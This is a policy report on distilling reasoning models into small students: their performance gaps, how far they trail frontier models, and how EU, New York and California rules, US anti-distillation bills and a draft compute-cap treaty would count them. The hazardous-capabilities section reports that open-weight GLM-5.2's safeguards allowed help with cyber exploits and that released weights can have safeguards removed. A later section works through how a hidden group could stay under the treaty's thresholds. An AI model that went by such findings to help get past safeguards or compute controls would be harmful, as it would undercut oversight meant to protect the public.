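Very small models can learn less from a reasoning model's long traces than from short solutions. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) call this the small model learnability gap in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They trained ten models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families on answers to 7,500 competition mathematics questions. In one comparison, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long traces and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short solutions. In the other, the teachers were ordinary Qwen2.5 models with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests.

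| Student | Long traces | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
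| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

Short solutions worked better than long ones for every student with 3 billion parameters or fewer, though the difference was negligible for Llama 3.2 3B. The evidence for using a smaller teacher is weaker. The smaller teacher was better only for students with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and the larger one was slightly better at 3 billion.

The proposed remedy is to mix the two types of training data. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on one long trace for every four short solutions, better than with either type alone. It scored 45.8 when trained on the larger and smaller teachers' answers in the same ratio. The model trained on the first mixture sometimes tried an alternative approach, as a reasoning model does, but its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training on long traces alone.

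Small distilled models can copy the form of long reasoning without learning when to stop. *Marco-o1 v2* (Yin, Zhao and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) describes distilled models that repeat a sentence or keep proposing alternatives until they run out of space, and never give an answer. The researchers tried a further stage of training on pairs of good and bad answers. When they chose the shortest good answers instead of the longest, the share of ineffective outputs fell from 28.4% to 16.2% on the MATH test and from 22.4% to 4.0% on following English instructions, but it rose from 51.7% to 60.0% on the harder AIME problems.

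The learnability gap can be reduced. It was much smaller for a 1.5B model specialised in mathematics, which suggests that a student needs some knowledge of a subject to learn from long reasoning about it. More training also helps, as VibeThinker-3B shows. The test settings may also have widened the gap. Li, Yue and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable token, which can make reasoning models get stuck in loops.

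### Contest problems and factual knowledge

Small students come closest to large models in contest mathematics and programming. A contest problem contains most of the facts needed to solve it, and good training data is easy to produce because a program can check the answers. Carrying out a long solution without a mistake remains difficult, and in Sun and colleagues' experiments even training on a million traces did not fully solve this.

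To answer a factual question, a model must already have the answer in its parameters, and a smaller model has fewer parameters to store facts in. Mistral's pruned models, for example, lost factual knowledge as they shrank but kept their mathematical skill.

Longer reasoning does not make up for this. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) gave 14 reasoning models, including DeepSeek's 7B, 8B and 14B students, three tests of factual knowledge without web access. They made the students reason longer by adding "Wait", as in *s1*, but none of the three students became consistently more accurate.

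The 14B student gave fewer wrong answers on one test when its reasoning grew from 530 to 1,580 tokens. But in 88.8% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, it declined to answer rather than answering correctly. Some other models became more likely to guess. For example, the reasoning of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to near certainty about a wrong date.

Zhao and colleagues explain the limit with information theory. Let A be the correct answer to a question about an arbitrary fact, such as someone's birthday, M the trained model, and R whatever the model writes. R depends on A only through M, so

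I(A; R) ≤ I(A; M)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Reasoning can help a model find or combine facts it has stored, but it cannot supply facts the model never stored. This limit applies to large models too. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed.

Giving the model documents removes this limit. *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches the British health service's web pages on medical conditions and passes the relevant text to a small Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on R1's reasoning about such pages. Its accuracy approached that of frontier models on this one subject, and the final training run for the 32B version took only about 80 GPU-hours. The model still has to understand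 the retrieved text, and the method works only where someone has written the answer down.

### Long tasks

A model acting as an agent takes many actions in a row, and its errors compound as they do over the steps of a long mathematical solution. If a task requires 32 actions, each succeeds 99% of the time, and the model cannot recover from a failure, it completes the task 72% of the time. At 95% per action, it completes the task only 19% of the time, so models that perform similarly on short tasks can differ greatly on long ones.

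Government tests of large open-weight models fit this pattern. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models on short security tasks and long exercises on simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long ones, it only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on a 32-step exercise it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a frontier model for this kind of work.

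AISI regards the long exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because one step was too hard or because the model could not sustain a plan, so compounding errors may be only part of the explanation.

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade 14B, a small student model, shows a similar contrast, beating R1-0528 on programming contests but falling well behind it at repairing real software. Repair tasks are longer, but they also require knowledge of existing programs and libraries, so task length alone does not explain the gap.

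### Unfamiliar problems

Small distilled models have little trouble with new questions of a familiar type. For example, DeepSeek's 7B student scored nearly as well on AIME 2026 as on AIME 2024. Types of problem that the developers did not have in mind during training are a harder test. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, cautions that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks.

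The scores Epoch AI collected include some examples that fit this warning. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B looks about as capable as gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond, where they scored 61% and 62%. But on MMLU-Pro, which covers a wider range of academic subjects, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and gpt-oss-20b scored 74%. Some of this gap may come from test settings, and a 4B model also has less room for knowledge.

Larger open models also seem to fall further behind closed ones on tests outside the usual subjects. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a spatial reasoning test in which models judge photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by about seven months on that test, compared with four months on Epoch's general index.

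One explanation is that a distilled student mainly learns what its examples cover. The 2023 study found this for facts, but reasoning habits can carry over to other subjects, as they did from a number game to science questions in Ren and colleagues' experiments. A small student's performance on an unfamiliar task therefore probably depends on whether the task requires new knowledge or only a careful approach.

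### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming GPU, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared small open models with the best models of any size on GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, Artificial Analysis' index and LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. According to a copy of the page on Longterm Wiki, the small models had up to 40 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, the largest would take up 20 gigabytes.

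These models include some of DeepSeek's distilled students, but not all the models were distilled. The 32B student scored 62% on GPQA Diamond in January 2025, matching the score OpenAI's o1-mini had reached four months earlier. By January, o1 had already scored 75%. A distilled 8B model reached 61% in May 2025, about eight months after o1-mini's result.

As of late October 2026, Epoch AI listed no newer estimate for consumer GPUs, but its general Epoch Capabilities Index can be used for a rough update. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a model with 35 billion parameters, in February 2026, and it scored 144.9. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0, February 2025) and OpenAI's o3 (147.3, April 2025), so the delay was about 10 to 12 months. The uncertainty is large, since Qwen's range of 141–151 also includes the score of GPT-5, released in August 2025.

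A small server can run larger models, such as GLM-5.2, and this reduces the delay. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also tested that model.

| Model and release date | Hardware | Measure | Comparable frontier model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 4.0 32B, July 2025 | One gaming GPU | GPQA Diamond (Epoch AI) | o1 | 7 months |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, July 2025 version | One gaming GPU | LMArena (Epoch AI) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 9 months |
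| Qwen 3.5 Flash, February 2026 | One gaming GPU | ECI (Epoch AI) | Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 | 10–12 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Eight H200s | Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Eight H200s | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Eight H200s | Long cyber exercises (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

Epoch AI found that open-weight models of any size trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day, it took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. This standard is generous because an open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring the open model to have the higher estimated score raises the delay to six months.

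The delay is probably longer on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch AI cites evidence that open models do relatively worse on these tests, plausibly because their developers tune more aggressively for public benchmarks. It thinks its four-month figure may be too low for this reason, and because its index leaves out the companies' unreleased models, which don't have enough public results. Epoch AI also expects the delay for small models to be somewhat longer in real use than on benchmarks, but gives no figure.

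It is unclear whether the delay for open models is growing or shrinking. The average delay for all open models rose from three months in Epoch AI's previous estimate to four. In cyber work, AISI found that the delay had shrunk from 6–10 months for models released between January and September 2025 to 4–7 months. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the delay at 6–7 months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model.

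All these delays depend on companies continuing to pretrain and publish new models. They measure how soon somebody releases a model of a given quality, not how soon a group with a few dozen chips could make one.

### Hazardous capabilities

The government evaluations of hazardous capability described here tested large open-weight models. One of them, GLM-5.2, has more than ten times as many parameters as DeepSeek's largest student. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at release, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest jumps in capability it had seen, and that its results do not predict whether open models will make similar jumps.

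Safeguards did little to limit these models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the comparison American models' safeguards did. The biology finding does not show how useful or accurate the model's answers would be. AISI points out that once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it.

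These results may not hold for a 32B student. Such a model would probably do better on short cyber tasks than on long operations, and its weaker factual knowledge would probably make it less reliable in biology. Anthropic has claimed that distilled students can help with dangerous work in both fields, but it gave no figures. Good scores in mathematics don't show whether small models can do this work, so evaluators would have to test them on it directly.

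## How the EU, New York and California count distilled models

The European Union, New York and California use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. A developer whose model crosses a threshold may still train it, but must publish safety documents, assess risks or report incidents. Although these laws don't cap compute, they are useful precedents for a cap because their drafters had to decide how much of the compute behind a distilled model to count.

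DeepSeek's 32B student is a good test case because distilling it took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, while pretraining its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally belongs to the first tier if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is also presumed under the Act to pose "systemic risk", the second tier, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

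The two tiers count compute differently. Only computation that directly updates the model's parameters counts towards 10²³. The total for 10²⁵ is cumulative and covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, including the earlier training of any weights the developer started from and the generation of synthetic data that is not public. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, all 100 count.

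The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a distilled model's teacher. They also exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, since a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Read literally, the second exclusion would let a developer lower its compute total by publishing its traces. A developer that buys traces from a closed model and keeps them private should count the compute used to generate them, but could only guess the figure because owners of closed models rarely publish the models' sizes.

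Under a separate rule, people who modify someone else's model become the provider of the modified model, with a provider's duties, only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission's indicator of such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the limit is a third of the relevant tier's threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

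This indicator works poorly for distillation. DeepSeek greatly improved Qwen2.5-32B's mathematical ability with roughly 1/1,700 of the base model's compute, which is surely a significant change in capability. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's commentary on Technology's Legal Edge, also reports cases in which fine-tuning quickly changed a model's capabilities with far less than a third of the compute. The Commission could still apply the underlying test of significant change, but a developer who relied on the one-third threshold would not expect it to.

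### New York's distillation clause

New York's legislature dealt with distillation explicitly. In an early version of its RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, any model made by distilling a frontier model was itself a frontier model, whatever it cost. The version that passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), added a cost condition. It defined a frontier model as either

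- a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a compute cost of over $100 million, or
- a model produced by distilling such a model at a compute cost of over $5 million.

The compute cost included only the final training run, priced at average US cloud rates. At $2 per GPU-hour, $5 million buys 2.5 million GPU-hours, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s, which is as much as Alibaba used to pretrain Qwen2.5-32B. The clause could therefore apply to a large company that pretrained a smaller model with a teacher's help, but to almost no one who fine-tuned a downloaded base model.

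The definition of distillation was also narrow, covering "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Reinforcement learning that uses a teacher's grades as rewards might not count as supervised learning. It is also unclear whether a student that matches its teacher in mathematics but knows far fewer facts has similar capabilities.

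New York's RAISE Act, as passed, imposed duties only on a "large developer" that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. The law firm Burgher Gray's critique, *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), warned that a startup with $30 million in capital could fall under the full rules by spending $5 million on distillation. The startup's model would have counted as a frontier model, but the startup would have had no duties because its spending was below the threshold.

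The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* repealed the RAISE Act's original text and replaced it with rules close to California's. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that both the distillation clause and the dollar threshold are gone. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

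### The current rule in California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. New York now uses the same wording. In both states, the strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

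It is unclear whether someone who fine-tunes another company's base model must count the compute from that company's training run. The laws' reference to the original run suggests they must. But both laws define a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold, which suggests that only the person's own compute counts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers, but this doesn't settle whether a company that trains the model further is one. Neither definition mentions a teacher model or the generation of training data.

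### The 32B student under each rule

| Rule | What counts | Student's total | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, becoming a provider by modifying a model | The student's run | 2 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| EU, systemic risk | The run, the base and non-public synthetic data | 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| New York, 2025 distillation clause | The final run's cost | $2,300–3,500 | $5 million |
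| California, and New York from 2027 | The run and possibly the base | At most 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |

The student is below every threshold. It comes closest to the EU's limit for systemic risk, and almost all the compute counted toward that limit comes from Alibaba's pretraining. If DeepSeek had been unable to estimate the base model's compute, the limit for modifiers would have been 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, still 16 times the compute of the student's run. New York's distillation clause would not have applied even to a far more expensive student, because the teacher was trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP and so was not a frontier model.

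A hidden programme could also avoid the EU rules by keeping its model private, because the rules apply to models placed on the EU market. The Commission counts some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as use in processes essential to a service for others, but private use by a small group would often not count.

### Four ways to count

A drafter who wants a rule to cover distilled models can count more of the compute used to make them. The table adds one component of that compute at a time, first for DeepSeek's student model and then for the same student with Llama 3 405B as its teacher.

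| What the total includes | DeepSeek's teacher | Llama 3 405B as teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own run | 2 × 10²¹ | 2 × 10²¹ |
| Also the base model's pretraining | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Also writing the traces | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Also the teacher's training | 7 × 10²⁴ | 4.2 × 10²⁵ |

The compute used in the student's training run alone is the simplest figure to report, because the developer knows it. But a threshold low enough to cover DeepSeek's student, say 10²¹ FLOP, equals only about 30 H100-days. That threshold would still not cover s1, yet it would cover a good deal of ordinary academic and commercial training, and even Ai2's smallest Olmicro model would be at the limit.

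Including the base model's pretraining makes the compute total far larger, but almost none of that total reflects the distillation. Every adaptation of a base model inherits the same total. If the base is above the threshold, a hospital that spends an hour teaching the model its letter format is covered, as is a team that teaches it to hack. If the base is well below the threshold, neither is covered. The EU's one-third rule excludes the hospital, but it also excludes nearly all distillation.

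DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to generate the traces it kept. Even if it had discarded nine out of ten, the total would have been about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is negligible compared with the compute used to train the base model. A rule that counts this compute would add paperwork for developers who use models to clean or translate text. An inspector would also struggle to check their figures, because a finished dataset does not show how many samples the developer discarded.

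**The teacher's training compute** is the only addition that reflects how much compute went into the ability being copied. Including it doubles the total with DeepSeek's teacher, but with Llama 3 405B it raises the total to four times the EU's systemic-risk threshold. A 1.5B model trained on a few hundred of Llama's answers would also exceed the threshold, no matter how little it learned from them.

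It is also hard to say which models count as teachers. Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 were both trained partly on text written by other models. Taken literally, the rule could make a frontier model the teacher of almost every recent model. New York's $5 million condition would have prevented most of this unintended coverage, but only by excluding cheap student models such as DeepSeek's.

### Testing capability instead

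The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10²⁵ FLOP, provided its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with "high-impact capabilities". The AI Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission expects the required level to rise over time, so a student model that matches last year's most advanced models may fall short of it.

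California's standard can also change over time. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition of a frontier model so that it still covers models at the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that this may require another law. A standard that moves with the frontier suits a law about new risks, but a rule meant to keep a particular dangerous ability from spreading would need a fixed one.

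### US measures against distillation itself

The main U.S. federal proposals target unauthorised copying and have no compute threshold. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 April, defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed, American-owned model's capabilities to train or improve another model. The extraction must also involve bypassing access controls, using fraudulent credentials, or breaking terms of service that specifically forbid such training. Investigators could infer that purpose from signs such as the volume of requests or the coordinated use of several accounts.

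The bill would require the government to identify foreign attackers and publish a list of them. Officials would then decide whether to add them to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it, and the president could freeze their US assets. The Senate's version, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, uses almost the same definition but makes both penalties mandatory unless the president grants a waiver.

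The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) objects that the House definition relies too heavily on terms of service, private contracts that companies can change at will. It proposes limiting the offence to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. That would protect researchers who break a minor term, but it would not cover someone who bought a thousand answers through one genuine account.

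Neither bill had become law by mid-November. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of its bill on 22 April, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass that bill on 15 November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. The U.S. Senate bill went to the Banking Committee on 5 August. A third, bipartisan bill would have NIST, the federal standards agency, write guidance on countering distillation attacks, according to Johnson (2026), *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

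The executive branch has done less. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes NSTM-4, a White House memorandum of 23 April on foreign distillation campaigns. In *AI Distillation Attacks*, the think tank IAPS urged the White House to specify which legal powers it would use against the companies responsible. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the government had put no company on the Entity List over distillation as of October. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) again recommended imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

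These bills would cover some copying that every compute threshold misses. They set no minimum amount of copying, so buying a thousand answers in breach of the owner's terms could qualify, although so small a purchase would show few of the listed warning signs. But the penalties apply only to foreign persons, and the definition covers only copying from closed American models. It would exclude a programme that trained its model on outputs from R1 or Kimi K3 running on its own servers, even if K3 had been trained on Claude's outputs.

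## A draft treaty that caps training compute

The EU, New York and California impose duties on developers of large training runs but allow the runs. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley have drafted a treaty that would forbid the largest ones. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction. They acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist, and they call their numbers best guesses.

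The draft dates from November 2025. Scher and colleagues have also published it in conference proceedings, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) informally outlines the draft's fifteen articles. The figures below come from the full 2025 text.

### What the draft would restrict

| Size of the training run | New model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
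| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

To get approval for a training run, a developer would have to hand over all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors would both be at the facility, and either could refuse. The run could use only methods on an approved list, and the coalition's technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Low-precision arithmetic would not lower the FLOP count, because the draft uses total operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

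The upper limit is deliberately below the compute used for some existing models, such as DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues compare this limit to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of ships they already had.

The draft also restricts hardware. Governments would have to register and monitor any cluster with more computing speed than 16 H100s or more accelerator memory than their combined 1,280 gigabytes. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections, or work together over a network. According to Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and individuals rarely own that many.

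The two kinds of limit support each other, because a small cluster takes a long time to do a large run. At 40% of peak speed, 16 H100s do about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP a day, so they would reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days, 10²³ in six months and 10²⁴ in five years. Scher and colleagues estimate about a week for 10²², which is roughly how long it would take at full speed. An unregistered cluster is therefore too slow to break the 10²⁴ limit, but a patient group could use one to break the 10²³ limit on existing models.

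The memory limit is meant to prevent secret training spread over many sites, but it also restricts which teachers an unregistered group can run. Eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes, which is below the limit and enough for R1 or GLM-5.2 at eight bits. Kimi K3 needs about 1,560 gigabytes, so a set of GPUs that can hold it would count as a registered cluster. The group could still run K3 slowly from ordinary server memory, which the draft does not count.

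### Distillation, existing weights and research

The draft treaty does not mention distillation in its definitions or its article on training. It defines a training run as any process that optimises a model's parameters, including fine-tuning and RL. Generating traces does not change the teacher's parameters, so the compute used for it would not count towards the student's total, and neither would the compute used to train the teacher.

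The base model's pretraining would not count either, because the draft treats all training of a model that existed before the treaty as post-training and measures only the new run. DeepSeek's 32B student would therefore count as about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, compared with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ under the EU's cumulative rule. The definitions also do not specify whether several runs on the same model count together, so a developer could try to split a large run into smaller ones.

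By Scher and colleagues' count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Because many of these are public, they consider it infeasible to stop people from using copies they have already downloaded, but feasible to stop large modifications. The 10²³ FLOP limit is meant to prevent such modifications, but it is not very low for this purpose. DeepSeek spent 147,000 GPU-hours turning its base model into R1, which is about 2 × 10²³ FLOP at 40% of peak speed. The actual total was probably lower, because RL usually runs more slowly than that.

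The draft also prohibits research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes generating data and post-training, so inventing a better way to distil reasoning would probably be restricted research. But applying a recipe that DeepSeek or the *s1* team published in 2025 is hardly research, and the list of approved methods wouldn't prevent it because the list applies only above 10²² FLOP.

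### Three runs under these rules

Suppose the treaty is in force and a group with 16 H100s wants to copy a reasoning model. The table compares two kinds of distillation with pretraining a new base model of the same size as Qwen2.5-32B, on as much text as that model was trained on.

| Run | FLOP that count | Time on 16 H100s | Rules broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student trained on 1,000 examples, like s1 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 26 minutes | None |
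| Student trained on 800,000 examples from a teacher the group runs itself | 2 × 10²¹ | About 17 days, including 13 to write the traces | None |
| New 32B base model | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | About 17 years | 10²⁴ limit, approval and, in practice, registration |

The first run uses about 1/2,000 of the compute that would require a report. An inspector would have almost nothing to look for. The group could buy or download the traces and finish training before anyone could get to the building.

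The second run takes longer and leaves more evidence, including the purchase of two servers, a 671-gigabyte download of R1 and more than two weeks of continuous power use. The draft asks governments to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of AI chips, which might reveal the purchase. But even an inspector who could read every file on the servers would find no violation, because none of the teacher, the 800,000 traces and the student breaks a limit. A group would have to register only if it used more hardware to save time, such as the 48 H100s assumed elsewhere in this report.

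Pretraining the 32B base model in six months would take about 560 H100s, which would cost around $17.5 million at the draft's 2025 price. The coalition would look for such a cluster through chip sales, power consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Splitting the chips across 35 sites with 16 each would still be illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together as one cluster. The draft would probably prevent this run if its inspectors were even minimally competent.

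A hidden group that needed its own base model would be more likely to settle for a smaller one. Repeating the pretraining of Olmicro 2.7B takes 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, or about five months on 16 H100s. The training run would break the rule on approval, but the cluster would not have to be registered, and inspectors would again have to find two servers. The group could also prune an old model if any were still available. The pruned model in Xu, Lu and colleagues' experiment needed only about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP of further training.

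### Three views of trailing copies

The draft would therefore leave most distillation legal. People disagree about how much that matters.

One view is that copies are tolerable as long as they trail the frontier. Pilz, Heim and Brown give part of the reasoning in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As training gets cheaper, more people can reach a given level of ability (the access effect). The developers with the most compute also get more for their money (the performance effect), so they tend to reach new abilities first, which gives everyone else some warning of what is about to spread.

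In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer and argues that using it well is more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to stop the spread. The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* describes the buffer as the time between when an ability is first demonstrated and when it is widely available. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that controlling development gets harder as the number of developers grows and blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They recommend reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread.

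These writers were discussing diffusion in general, and a treaty changes the argument in two ways. If it stops the frontier from advancing, student models no longer get better teachers, which limits what copying can achieve and makes copies easier to tolerate. But the performance effect also stops while the access effect continues, so copies gradually catch up with the frontier and defenders lose the advantage of having better models than attackers. The buffer is longer for abilities no model has reached yet, but it still runs out for existing ones.

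Scher and colleagues take a more conditional view. They argue that AI abilities grow through both compute and better algorithms, so limiting only one lets developers make progress through the other. A cap on training therefore needs thresholds that the coalition can lower and a ban on some research. They also admit that their approach depends on timing. If someone has already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would require much more intrusive measures.

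Other critics think the whole approach is a poor fit. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* argues that models like DeepSeek's, which run on local hardware, have made it impossible to detect misuse or verify how people use them, and that methods borrowed from nuclear inspections are no longer enough. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* concludes that adversaries' access to computing power now matters less than whether the systems they might attack can withstand an attack.

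Scher and colleagues would answer that AI does have a physical bottleneck, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. That bottleneck applies to pretraining but not to distilling a 32B student, which starts from an already pretrained base model stored as a 65-gigabyte file.

### Whether students can overtake their teachers

The tolerant view holds only if distilled models stop improving when frontier models do. If each student model could surpass its teacher and then train a better student, a hidden group could keep advancing without larger models.

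NVIDIA's 14B student overtook its teacher in programming contests after RL, but not on GPQA Diamond. The gains came where a program could check the answers, and there is little evidence that a small group could repeat them across all kinds of work. A chain of students, each teaching the next, would still depend on the knowledge in its first base model.

The draft's limits leave room for such RL. Alibaba's run on Qwen3-8B took 17,920 GPU-hours, or 47 days on 16 GPUs. If the GPUs ran at 40% of peak speed, this would be 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, enough to require approval, but at 15% it would be just under the 10²² threshold. DeepSeek's work on R1 would occupy 16 GPUs for more than a year. A hidden group could therefore train good specialist models, but a new general teacher model would take more patience and skill.

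The legal frontier could also advance somewhat, because a company could train its best existing model with up to 10²³ FLOP of RL if the inspectors agreed. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, generating attempts and training on them takes about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so the limit allows roughly 125 billion tokens, about 29 times the size of DeepSeek's distillation dataset. If the company then sold access to the improved model, outsiders would have a better teacher to distill from.

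### Whether existing models are already dangerous

Scher and colleagues consider runs below 10²² FLOP safe to leave alone because models trained at that scale have so far seemed innocuous. This is reasonable for models trained from scratch, but not for a distilled student that falls below the threshold only because the draft doesn't count the compute used to train its base model. DeepSeek's 32B student counts as 2 × 10²¹ FLOP under the draft, but pretraining its base model took roughly 1,700 times as much compute.

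Nobody has published a good answer to whether such a student is dangerous. The British and American government tests covered far larger open models, such as GLM-5.2. The Arms Control Association argues that a cheap local model could greatly help a group seeking weapons of mass destruction. Small students are weakest in the detailed factual knowledge that such a group would lack, but the group could instead run GLM-5.2 on eight H200s without registering them.

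If existing open models are enough to cause serious harm, the critics are right that a cap on training comes too late to prevent it. Governments would have to protect the likely targets instead. But the treaty is mainly meant to prevent superintelligence, and a model can help a criminal without bringing anyone closer to superintelligence. The exception is a model that can do AI research well, because it could help find algorithms that make the caps obsolete.

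The timing has also become less favourable. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, but warned that delay could undermine it. Developers have since published the weights of much stronger models, including Kimi K3, and these would all count as existing models if the treaty came into force now.

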